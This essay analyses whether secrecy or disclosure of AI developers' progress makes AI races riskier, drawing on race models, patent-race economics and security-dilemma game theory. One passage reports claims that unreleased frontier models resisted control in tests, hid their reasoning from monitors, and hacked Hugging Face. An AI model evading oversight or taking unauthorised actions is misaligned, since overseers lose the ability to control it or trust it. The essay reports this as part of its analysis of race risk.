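# Does not knowing rivals' AI progress make AI races more dangerous?

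## What AI rivals know about each other, and what they do not

In writing on AI safety, a race is a contest in which each side gains by being ahead and can go faster by giving up some safety. The sides may be companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or states, mainly the United States and China. Researchers worry about such races because the technology may cause a catastrophe that harms every side. They call the probability of that catastrophe the disaster risk.

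Some of what rivals in an AI race want to know about each other is public, some can be estimated with patient analysis, and much never leaves the companies. Scholars disagree about whether these gaps in their knowledge make the race more or less dangerous. The disagreement is hard to follow without first defining a "more intense" race and identifying exactly what the rivals do not know.

### Speed, safety work and disaster risk

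People call a race more intense when developers build faster, when they do less safety work, or when a disaster becomes more likely, but these don't always happen together. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) distinguishes speed from risk in a model of two firms. Each firm chooses a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate *g* between zero and one. *D* is the leading firm's capability minus that threshold. There is no disaster risk while *D* is zero or negative. Once *D* is positive, a disaster can happen at any moment, with a hazard rate that stays level or rises as *D* grows.

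Firms developing AI at full speed can face less risk than firms that have stopped, depending on where they start relative to the safety threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that safety advances at half the top speed of development (*g* = 1/2), that capability is measured in years of work at top speed, and that the hazard is a flat 5% a year whenever capability is above the threshold (*D* > 0). Two tied firms that start one unit below the threshold can develop at full speed for two years without risk. If they instead start one unit above it and stop all development, the threshold takes two years to reach them, and the chance of disaster over that time is 1 − e^(−0.05 × 2), or about 9.5%.

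Safety work is separate from development speed, and models of AI races treat it differently. Fudenberg and Koh's firms do not choose how much safety work to do, since the threshold rises by itself, whereas in the older model of Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman it is the only thing developers choose. Evidence that companies speed up when a rival releases something does not show that they test less, and neither finding would measure disaster risk.

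### Position, conduct and intent

A developer may not know its rival's position (how capable the rival is), conduct (whether the rival is racing or holding back), or intent (whether the rival would hold back if others did). It can learn one of these and still know little about the others, as events in the autumn of 2026 show.

AI developers can learn about a rival's position from the scores it publishes. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, announced that his company's newest base model scored 0.819 on a test set that belongs to OpenAI. A base model is what a developer has after pretraining, the long first stage in which a system learns patterns from a mass of text. The score, log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Suleyman put the model in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the announcement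 reproduced in thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI therefore has a good idea of how strong that Microsoft model is, but it cannot work out from the score whether Microsoft is already training a successor at full speed, or whether Microsoft would wait if OpenAI waited.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that, according to a company spokesperson, Anthropic delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. A rival who reads this learns about Anthropic's conduct, but not how capable its models already were. Nor can the rival infer that Anthropic would match another company's pause, because better security is worth a delay whether or not anyone else is pausing.

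AI companies may know what a rival wants without knowing what it is doing. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly argued for pacing, which means holding development to a speed at which safety work can keep up. But as thezvi points out, Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public, includes the caveat that the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". This is not necessarily hypocritical, because a company that would gladly stop if everyone stopped may race for as long as the others do. A rival that fully believed Amodei would therefore still have to find out how fast Anthropic was developing its models.

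### What outsiders can see

Released models are the easiest thing to observe. Anyone can buy access to a competitor's product and test it, and independent groups publish scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps free databases on the AI industry, lists more than 3,200 systems and records results on over 40 tests. These scores are an imperfect guide to a rival's position because they describe what a developer last chose to release and become less informative over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks leaderboards are becoming obsolete, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

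Rivals can estimate each other's chip purchases indirectly. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, has disclosed that its top four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the big cloud companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against the companies' reported spending. By its count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's tracked AI computing power, or compute, at the end of 2025.

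The number of chips a developer owns doesn't show how many it can use, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs and much of Google's fleet is not available to Google DeepMind. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) therefore estimates how many chips five developers could use in December 2025. It counts them in H100-equivalents, which convert each chip into a number of Nvidia H100s based on how many operations it can perform.

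| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that ranking the top two is close to guessing. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so the estimators infer this from electrical power and spending, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) acknowledges that the result involves some guesswork. The estimates describe December 2025, so they were already nine months old when they came out in September 2026. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and at that pace a chip fleet nearly triples in nine months.

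Large data centres are harder to conceal. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI describes how analysts find candidate sites through company announcements, news reports and other databases, then study them in permits and satellite images. The analysts infer from the visible cooling equipment how much power the computers inside can draw. When they know the number and type of chips, they calculate the power from those instead, which is more reliable. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists argues for using satellite images as an independent check because permits and company statements are not enough by themselves.

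Late in 2026, Epoch AI covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing hardware, more than New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. The largest site was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts, followed by the Amazon site at New Carlisle that serves Anthropic, at 1,037. Early in November, Epoch AI had still ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts.

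A rival could conclude only so much from such figures. About four times in five, the estimate for a site falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Colossus 2 means a range of roughly 890 to 1,740 megawatts. The list is also incomplete. In September, its 86 sites held about 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Above all, the images show how much capacity a company has, but its conduct depends on how it uses that capacity. A site can host many jobs at once for several customers, and SpaceX rents out part of its capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving its users. It could change that split completely without moving any chips, so satellites would not detect the change.

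Americans know less about AI development in China than at home. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts and about 81,000 H100-equivalents, against 1,475,000 at Colossus 2. This comparison helps show where the rivals stand. But ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know what China does with its compute without something like a know-your-customer scheme, which would require suppliers to identify who is using it.

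### What stays inside the companies

A developer's best model is often unavailable to outsiders. Fudenberg and Koh distinguish deployed capability, which is public, from internal capability, which is often private, and cite METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, on the gap between them. On 24 November 2026 Mills reported, from more than two dozen unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. "Far more powerful" is not a measurement, and the sources included employees who fear that their executives will put profit first. But there was also concrete evidence, as an Anthropic mathematician had by then used a still unreleased "research" version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for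 more than 150 years. Competitors could study the proof but had no access to the model.

Two days earlier, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) had published OpenAI's internal log-perplexity measurements, which developers usually guard as trade secrets. They fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and then to around 0.76, the level at which, Pachocki reports, OpenAI's models began to settle long-standing open problems in mathematics. Thezvi sees a large improvement in the graph between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, then a further gap to OpenAI's next internal model, which is close to what a rival would most like to know.

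Even so, a rival who relied on this one measure would sometimes badly misjudge a competitor's progress, because the measure covers only pretraining. On the same graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score nearly alike despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from post-training, the later stage that shapes a base model's behaviour and teaches it to reason at length.

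Training methods also weaken the link between compute and capability. Suleyman told Microsoft's staff in October that the company had trained its new base model with a quarter of the compute that OpenAI spent on a comparable one and had got better results. He was praising his own team, so the figure deserves some discount, but if it is even roughly right, estimates of capability based on chip counts can be off by a factor of several. He also said that Microsoft had run the comparison with OpenAI's models confidentially, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese-language report that relays Business Insider. Microsoft is an investor in OpenAI as well as a competitor, and it sees things that Google or a Chinese developer does not, so some rivals know more than others.

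The hardest things for outsiders to observe are a developer's safety margins, including how thoroughly it has tested a system, how well it can contain it, and how much risk it is willing to take. Mills's sources say that the strongest internal models have been difficult or impossible to control in tests, and that some hide their reasoning from the people who monitor them. OpenAI answers that it has adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Competitors cannot check either account. Sometimes the public learns how thin a margin was only after it has failed, as when unreleased models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the terms of Fudenberg and Koh's model, outsiders can estimate some of the ingredients of a rival's capability, but they see little of its current speed and almost nothing of *D*, the distance above safety, on which the disaster risk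 depends.

### Two opposite pieces of advice

Pachocki acknowledged that his figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this commercial concern. There are also credible arguments both for and against the view that such disclosure makes AI races safer.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model suggests that rivals who know how close they are will cut more corners on safety, so some ignorance protects everybody. Scholars of arms control, however, start from the security dilemma, in which one side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe and respond in kind. They expect a side that cannot see its rival's progress to assume the worst and speed up. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when rivals can observe internal capability only after a delay, which also counts against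 secrecy.

The case for ignorance is mainly about where rivals stand in the race, and the case for openness is mainly about their conduct and intent, so each may be right about its own subject. But a single disclosure can reveal both kinds of information. OpenAI's graph shows competitors how far ahead or behind they are, and OpenAI also presents it as a step towards pacing. Publishing it made the race more dangerous according to the first argument and safer according to the second.

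## The case that knowing rivals' progress raises the risk

The case that knowing rivals' progress raises the risk rests mainly on a short mathematical model from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) concluded that an AI race grows more dangerous as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. They called this an information hazard, a harm that comes from knowing something true.

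Their formulas support a narrower claim. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But once each team knows its own capability, learning about the others can make the race more or less dangerous, depending on how much the teams mind losing to each other and how much they gain by cutting corners.

### The rules of the race

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability, *c*, independently and at random, with every value between 0 and *μ* equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the disaster risk depends only on the winner's safety level.

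Total safety lowers a team's score by exactly one point, so *μ* measures how much capability counts compared with skipping precautions. When *μ* is 0.5, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest by dropping all its precautions while the other keeps them. When *μ* is 10, two teams' capabilities differ by more than three points on average, so giving up a point of safety rarely changes who wins.

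A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is enmity. If a team and its rival have both chosen safety level *s*, winning is worth *s* on average and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so a team gains *es* on average by winning.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. A team considering a small cut in safety always faces the same trade-off. The cut makes the team more likely to win, but if it would have won anyway, the cut only adds to the risk of disaster.

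### What the teams know

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/*μ*, for an expected gain of ε × *es*/*μ*. The expected loss is ε/*n*, the added risk multiplied by the chance that the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

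When each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals', Armstrong and colleagues assume that stronger teams still end up with higher scores. A team therefore wins when all the others are weaker, which has probability (*x*/*μ*)^(*n*−1). A weak team seldom wins, so it seldom suffers from the risk it adds, while a small cut in safety raises its chance of winning by a large proportion. Balancing these effects, a team chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/*k*, where *k* = *en* − *e* + 1. Teams with a capability of *k* or more take every precaution, and below that level weaker teams are less careful.

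When every team knows every capability, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up has to set its own safety below *s* − Δ. It would then get slightly less than *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses exactly that level, or total safety if Δ is larger than *e*. If the top two teams are equally capable, they choose no safety.

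The disaster risk in each case is 1 minus the winner's safety, averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have drawn.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *μ*/(*en*) | 1 − *μ*/(*en*) if *μ* < *en*; otherwise 0 |
| Its own capability (private information) | *x*/*k* | 1 − *nμ*/((*n*+1)*k*) if *μ* < *k*; otherwise *k*^*n*/((*n*+1)*μ*^*n*) |
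| Every capability (public information) | Δ/*e* | 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n*+1)), plus (*μ*−*e*)^(*n*+1)/(*e*(*n*+1)*μ*^*n*) if *μ* ≥ *e* |

### When secrecy is safer and when it is not

These formulas give the following risks for four example races.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | *μ* | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
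| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

When *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, two teams that know neither team's capability take every precaution. If each learns its own capability, the risk rises to 33%, and if each also learns its rival's, the risk rises by another nine percentage points. So even in a case that fits the paper's conclusion, most of the added risk comes from teams learning their own capability.

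With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 0.5, public information is safer than private information. Under private information, a team needs a capability of 1.5 before it takes every precaution, but no team can have more than 0.5, so even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only a third. A team that is far ahead does not know it, so it still takes risks to win. Under public information, the leader can see its lead, and with a lead of 0.5 it takes every precaution. The average lead is only a sixth of a point, but a leader with that lead still chooses more safety than the average winner does under private information.

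At *μ* = 10, secrecy becomes much safer. When two bitter rivals know only their own capabilities, the winner cuts corners only if both teams have drawn a capability below 2, which happens 4% of the time. When they can see each other's capabilities, the leader cuts corners whenever its lead is smaller than 1, however strong both teams are, which happens 19% of the time. With five teams, the winner is even more likely to have a close rival and less likely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues note that, as *μ* grows, the risk under private information shrinks in proportion to 1/*μ*^*n*, but the risk under public information shrinks only in proportion to 1/*μ*.

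When two teams race with an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer than private information until *μ* reaches about 1.67, where the risk is 27% either way. If their enmity is 0.1, private information becomes safer only once *μ* passes about 4.1, where the risk is only about 2.4%. So when two rivals mind losing far less than they mind a disaster, secrecy helps only in races that are already fairly safe. If their enmity is 1, public information is never safer.

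Nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for today's AI developers. If thorough safety work takes a small share of a developer's effort, skipping it would gain little, so *μ* is high and secrecy is safer in the model. If being safe means pausing for a year while a rival continues, *μ* is low. Enmity is presumably well below 1 between companies that would much rather lose customers than live through a catastrophe. It could be higher between governments that see each other as military threats.

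### Which ignorance is on offer

Secrecy between rivals cannot produce the zero-risk column in the table, because that column requires each team to be ignorant of its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues defended this assumption in 2013 by pointing out that AI researchers knew what resources and knowledge they had but not how hard AI was or which routes would lead to it. A developer that does not know how far away the finish line is may still be partly in that position. But developers measure their own systems, as OpenAI's graph showed, and are unlikely to stop doing so to make the race safer.

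The policy choice is therefore between something like private information and something like public information. AI developers are currently between the two, because they have only rough estimates of each other's compute. Clearly disclosing who is ahead would move them towards public information.

*Racing to the Precipice* recommends encouraging teams to share more when *μ* and enmity are low, and to keep what they know secret when either is higher. A footnote adds that secrecy can hinder trust between teams, making it harder for them to reach an agreement if they need one.

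This footnote matters because Armstrong and colleagues also want teams to reduce enmity by building trust, sharing technologies or merging their projects, and it is hard to do any of these without revealing some of one's progress to a rival. By their formulas, two teams with *μ* = 2 and an enmity of 1 face a 33% risk under secrecy and a 42% risk under public information. But if openness reduced enmity to 0.76, the risk under public information would also be 33%, and at an enmity of 0.5 it would be 23%. Openness that builds even moderate trust can therefore be safer than secrecy, although the model cannot predict how much trust a given disclosure would build.

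The journal version of *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is a little more cautious than the earlier one. It presents the results as a guide to safer development "should these results persist in more realistic models". Some later economists use the model for a different purpose. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for instance, cites it for the finding that the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives, and does not mention its result about information.

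### Evidence from patent races

Economists studied races between firms for decades before anyone applied the idea to AI. In a patent race, several firms work on the same invention, and the first to finish gets the exclusive right to sell it. In many models of these races, firms can see each other's progress, so the models help show how rivals behave when they know how far apart they are.

Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, find that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap closes. In an example from John Vickers's doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), two firms compete for a prize worth *V*, which goes to the first to complete a fixed number of research stages. The harder a firm works, the sooner it is likely to finish its current stage, and the cost of effort rises with its square. When both firms have one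 stage left, each works at a rate of 0.667*V*. If the leader has one stage left and the follower has two, the leader's rate falls to 0.378*V* and the follower's to 0.250*V*. If the follower has three stages left, the leader's rate falls to 0.170*V*, and the follower has almost given up, working at 0.069*V*.

Like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, these firms compete hardest when they know they are close. But the example also shows that both sides may compete less hard when they learn that the gap is large, and Vickers does not compare these races with ones in which the firms cannot see each other's progress. The example therefore shows that revealing a near tie would intensify a race, but not whether disclosure intensifies races on average.

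Laboratory tests give this pattern mixed support. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) randomly paired volunteers in a simulated investment race with complete information and found that average effort was highest among tied players. An earlier experiment, which took its title from Harris and Vickers' paper *Racing with uncertainty*, found that investment mostly did not vary with the gap between players as Harris and Vickers had predicted. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and followers did not give up as the gap widened.

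In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) directly compare secrecy and openness in a race between two firms. Each firm's invention improves at random times, and either firm can file a patent at any moment, which ends the race and gives it the larger reward. Each must therefore weigh the value of a better invention against the risk that the other files first.

When the firms can see each other's progress, a firm that expects its rival to file soon is willing to file a less valuable invention now, which makes the rival willing to file an even less valuable one. When progress is secret, neither firm knows whether the other is close to filing, so each has less reason to rush. The fear of being beaten still grows with time, since a rival that has not yet filed has had longer to improve its invention, and each firm gradually lowers its standards. Hopenhayn and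 Squintani prove that, under certain conditions on the rewards, the race lasts longer on average when progress is private. Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012), in *Potential competition in preemption games*, find a similar benefit in a model where a firm does not know whether it has a competitor at all. In their model, private information tends to reduce the value that firms waste by rushing.

In AI, filing a patent would correspond to releasing a system, and waiting longer would leave more time to test it. The comparison fits in one important way, because Hopenhayn and Squintani assume that each firm knows the other's research resources but not its results, which is roughly the position of AI developers. But the pace of research in their model never changes, so the finding is about when firms stop and file, and it does not show that secrecy would slow down AI research. Two firms would do better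 to pool their information and profits than to keep their results secret. If the loser's reward does not depend on what the winner has invented, they would then wait even longer.

Secrecy can also prolong a race that openness would end. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, models firms that can vary how hard they work but see each other's efforts only after a delay. The delay gives the follower a chance to overtake before the leader can react, so both compete hard. As the delay shrinks towards zero, the leader can respond immediately to any increase in the follower's effort, and the follower drops out even if it is only slightly behind.

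The two findings are compatible because the firms hide different things. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, firms hide how much progress they have made, which reduces their rivals' fear of being beaten. In the older paper, firms hide how hard they are working, which lets a firm that is behind try to surprise the leader. If this carries over to AI, keeping a model's test scores secret may make a race less intense, while keeping a new training run secret may make it more intense.

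However, rushing in a patent race only costs the firms money. Fudenberg and Koh note that the classic models, unlike their own, leave out the possibility that one firm's research could cause a disaster for all of them. Patent races therefore support the idea that rivals respond to a narrow gap, but they cannot show how much firms would still respond if they also feared what they were building.

### Does the result depend on a cliff?

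In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a team that is ahead by any margin wins everything. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post based on work with Nuño Sempere, argues that this assumption drives results like theirs. The post starts with two teams that divide equal resources between safety and capabilities, and the team that spends more on capabilities always wins. A team's expected reward therefore jumps when its capabilities spending passes its rival's. A team that is slightly behind can get ahead by moving a tiny sum out of safety, so it gives up almost nothing for a large gain. Its rival then does the same. The jump in reward remains even if the teams think a rival's safe AI is much better than a disaster.

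The post then removes the cliff by giving each team some chance of finishing first however the two divide their resources. To decide whether to cut safety, a team divides the proportional fall in its chance of building a safe AI by the proportional rise in its chance of winning. It should cut safety only if the result is smaller than the proportional loss it would suffer if the rival won. This loss equals the enmity when the two teams are equally careful.

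Suppose a cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning from 50% to 51%, a relative increase of 2%, and lowers the chance that its AI is safe from 80% to 79.2%, a relative decrease of 1%. The decrease is half the increase, so the cut is worthwhile only if enmity is above about 0.5. If the team knows its rival is more careful, losing is less bad, and the team has less reason to cut safety. Information about a rival's conduct can thus make a team safer even in a model with no agreements or trust.

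One reader argues in the comments below the post that hiding capabilities reduces the risk in the original model because a team that cannot see its rival does not know how much safety it has to give up to win. But if luck already decides much of the race, because experiments fail or breakthroughs come unexpectedly, teams face that uncertainty anyway and secrecy adds little. The reader adds that a developer who comes second can still capture a lot of value, and concludes that it probably does no harm for teams to learn a bit more about each other.

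Luck plays a large part in Vickers's patent-race example, where a firm that is one stage ahead with one stage to go wins only about 80% of the time. But the firms still compete hardest when they are level. Uncertainty about who will win therefore weakens the effect of a close race but doesn't remove it. How much it weakens the effect depends on decisiveness, or how likely a small lead is to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager vary decisiveness in a later model.

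The reader's point about second place concerns the size of the prize, and Armstrong and colleagues' model can partly account for it through enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a commitment by every firm to donate a share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. The donations narrow but don't close the gap between winning and losing, so the firms behave as if their enmity were lower. If they pledge half the prize and value the donations as highly as money they keep, an enmity of 1 has the effect of 0.5. For two teams with *μ* = 2, this cuts the risk from 42% to 23% under public information and from 33% to 19% under private information. Secrecy remains slightly safer in this example.

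Bova and colleagues also find that firms often have more reason to join such a scheme after learning each other's capabilities. A firm that can see how close and dangerous the race is can also see what it would gain from making the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves this out, because its teams can respond to what they learn only by choosing how careful to be.

### A race with a single move

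The teams in the original model also choose only once and at the same time. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that a static race like this leaves out whether rivals can observe each other's behaviour and coordinate over time. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the equilibrium in practice through a ratchet, in which each team reduces its safety a little in response to the others' reductions, but their formulas do not include this process. Under public information, the teams know each other's capabilities, but they never observe each other's safety work and cannot reward a rival for being careful.

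The model therefore applies to disclosures of a developer's position but not of its conduct. Models in which rivals watch each other over time are better suited to studying conduct.

Another comment on the forum post suggests that a realistic race would have hundreds of rounds, with each team gaining money and power in proportion to its investment in capabilities. A company in such a race has a reason to neglect safety in every round, whether or not it can see its rivals, because better products bring in revenue to pay for the next round. Knowing the exact gap would then matter less than Armstrong and colleagues suggest. Their model may still describe the last stretch of a race, if the race reaches a point where the first team to finish takes everything.

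## The case that secrecy breeds worst-case assumptions

Every team in Armstrong and colleagues' model knows that its rivals are racing. Governments and companies are often unsure whether theirs are, and many international relations scholars think this uncertainty can itself start a race. Two sides that would both rather hold back may speed up because neither can be sure the other will hold back.

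The argument begins with the political scientist John Herz, who traced the security dilemma to groups that live side by side with no authority over them (*Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, 1950). As each group builds up its power, the others have to "prepare for the worst", and this cycle can begin even if nobody wants a conflict.

Herz's cycle does not depend on secrecy, because a neighbour's army can be frightening even in plain view. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that inspections help when each side would cooperate if it expected the other to. They relieve immediate worries and give warning of new dangers, which makes it safer to cooperate now. But even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee that a rival will stay peaceful.

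### Telling attack from defence

Jervis argues that the strength of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether rivals can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. Together, these two variables produce four situations.

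| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look alike | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but both sides may still feel safe |
| Preparations look different | No security dilemma; states can still attack, but others get warning | Doubly stable |

For AI, the question about attack is whether a country with better AI could overpower a rival before the rival could respond. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) collect the main fears in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. AI might locate a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that lets nothing through, and either could leave the rival unable to retaliate. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such plans even if a superintelligence were behind them, and that others expect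 spying to erase any lead.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, on which only the top level would keep out a determined government. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as the most capable humans.) If they are right, a country that learns of a rival's progress a little late may still be able to catch up by spying, so it has less reason to panic.

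Preparations for attack and defence are probably harder to tell apart in AI than they were in parts of the nuclear arms race. Jervis's example of a distinguishable weapon is the submarine-launched missile of the 1970s. It was probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and was little use against enemy submarines, so a country that relied on it could retaliate but could not easily disarm an enemy. If both superpowers had relied on such missiles, each could have built as many as it liked without threatening the other's missiles. By contrast, a general-purpose AI model that can find software flaws for its owner to repair can also find flaws for its owner to attack.

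Jervis expected peaceful states to get advance warning as long as an attacker needed time to build its weapons and could not disguise them. AI developers can keep their best models unreleased, so rivals may get no such warning, which makes the security dilemma worse. Rendall and colleagues add that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments can therefore honestly disagree about which of them is ahead.

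AI therefore belongs mostly in the top row of the table, and its column depends on how much a lead is worth. Leaders' beliefs about the value of a lead may matter as much as its actual value. Jervis's nearest example of a doubly dangerous world is Europe before 1914, when leaders thought attackers had a big advantage, until trenches and machine guns proved them wrong.

### Holding back as a bet on the rival

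Jervis analysed the dilemma with simple games. A game with invented payoffs shows when information about a rival matters. Two sides each choose whether to race or hold back. Each side gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone.

Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each side, racing while the rival holds back is worth 3, mutual racing is worth 2, and holding back while the rival races is worth 0. If a side thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better only if *p* is above 2/3. If each side puts *p* at 60%, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing is worth 2.6, so both race and get 2 each. At 70%, both would hold back and get 4 each.

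Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A hunter who suspects that another will run off after a rabbit is better off chasing one himself.

The argument for openness fails if racing while the rival holds back is worth 5. Racing is then worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* from holding back, however much a side trusts its rival. A side that saw its rival holding back would still race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and if the sides play only once, knowing the rival's choice makes no difference.

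Information can even do harm if mutual racing is the worst outcome of all. Suppose that racing alone is worth 5, holding back while the rival races is worth 1, and mutual racing is worth 0 because it so often ends in disaster. In this game of chicken, a side races only if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will hold back. The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström point out in *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011) that uncertainty can promote peace in such games by keeping greed in check. A side that cannot tell whether its rival has stopped may not dare to race.

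| Game | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Holding back is better if the rival's chance of holding back is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | at least 67% |
| Stag hunt with quick detection | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | at least 33% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | irrelevant (racing is always better) |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | at most 50% |

The second row shows that openness can help without making anyone more trusting. Jervis thought the security dilemma was driven most strongly by the fear of being exploited, represented here by the payoff for holding back alone. A side that quickly detects its rival racing can start racing too, so it loses less. If quick detection raises that payoff from 0 to 1.5, two sides with 60% trust in each other will both hold back. The same change makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma.

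The case against secrecy is therefore strongest if AI rivals are in a stag hunt, where each would hold back if it were sure the other would. A government that hopes to dominate its rival would not hold back even with that assurance.

### How a small doubt spreads

Trust of 60% is low. Rivals who are nearly certain of each other's good intentions might seem safe, and the political scientist Andrew Kydd's 1997 spiral model supports this view, as Baliga and Sjöström explain in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004). In the model, some states are greedy and want war, others want only security, and a state does not know which kind it faces. If greedy states are rare enough, the security seekers have no reason to arm.

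Baliga and Sjöström replaced the two kinds of state with a continuous range, from states that always want to arm to states that arm only if almost sure the other side will. In this model, even a tiny chance of facing a state that always arms can make everyone arm.

The simpler version in *The Hobbesian Trap* can be worked through with numbers. Suppose a side gains 1 by racing alone and loses 11 by holding back alone. Racing also lowers each side's payoff by an amount that only that side knows, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10. If both hold back, each gets 0.

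The 10% of sides whose cost of racing is below 1 race whatever their rival does. A side with a cost of 1.5 would rather hold back if its rival did. But there is a 10% chance that its rival is one that always races, so it would lose 1.1 on average by holding back and 0.6 by racing. It therefore races, and so does every other side with a cost below 2. Now 20% of sides race, which is enough to make sides with a cost below 3 race, and so on until every side does.

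Distrust still spreads when aggressors are rarer. If a side gains only 0.1 from being the only one to race, just 1% of sides would always race, yet the reasoning still ends with everyone racing, after 27 steps instead of 10. Few officials would think that far ahead, so in practice distrust might stop spreading sooner.

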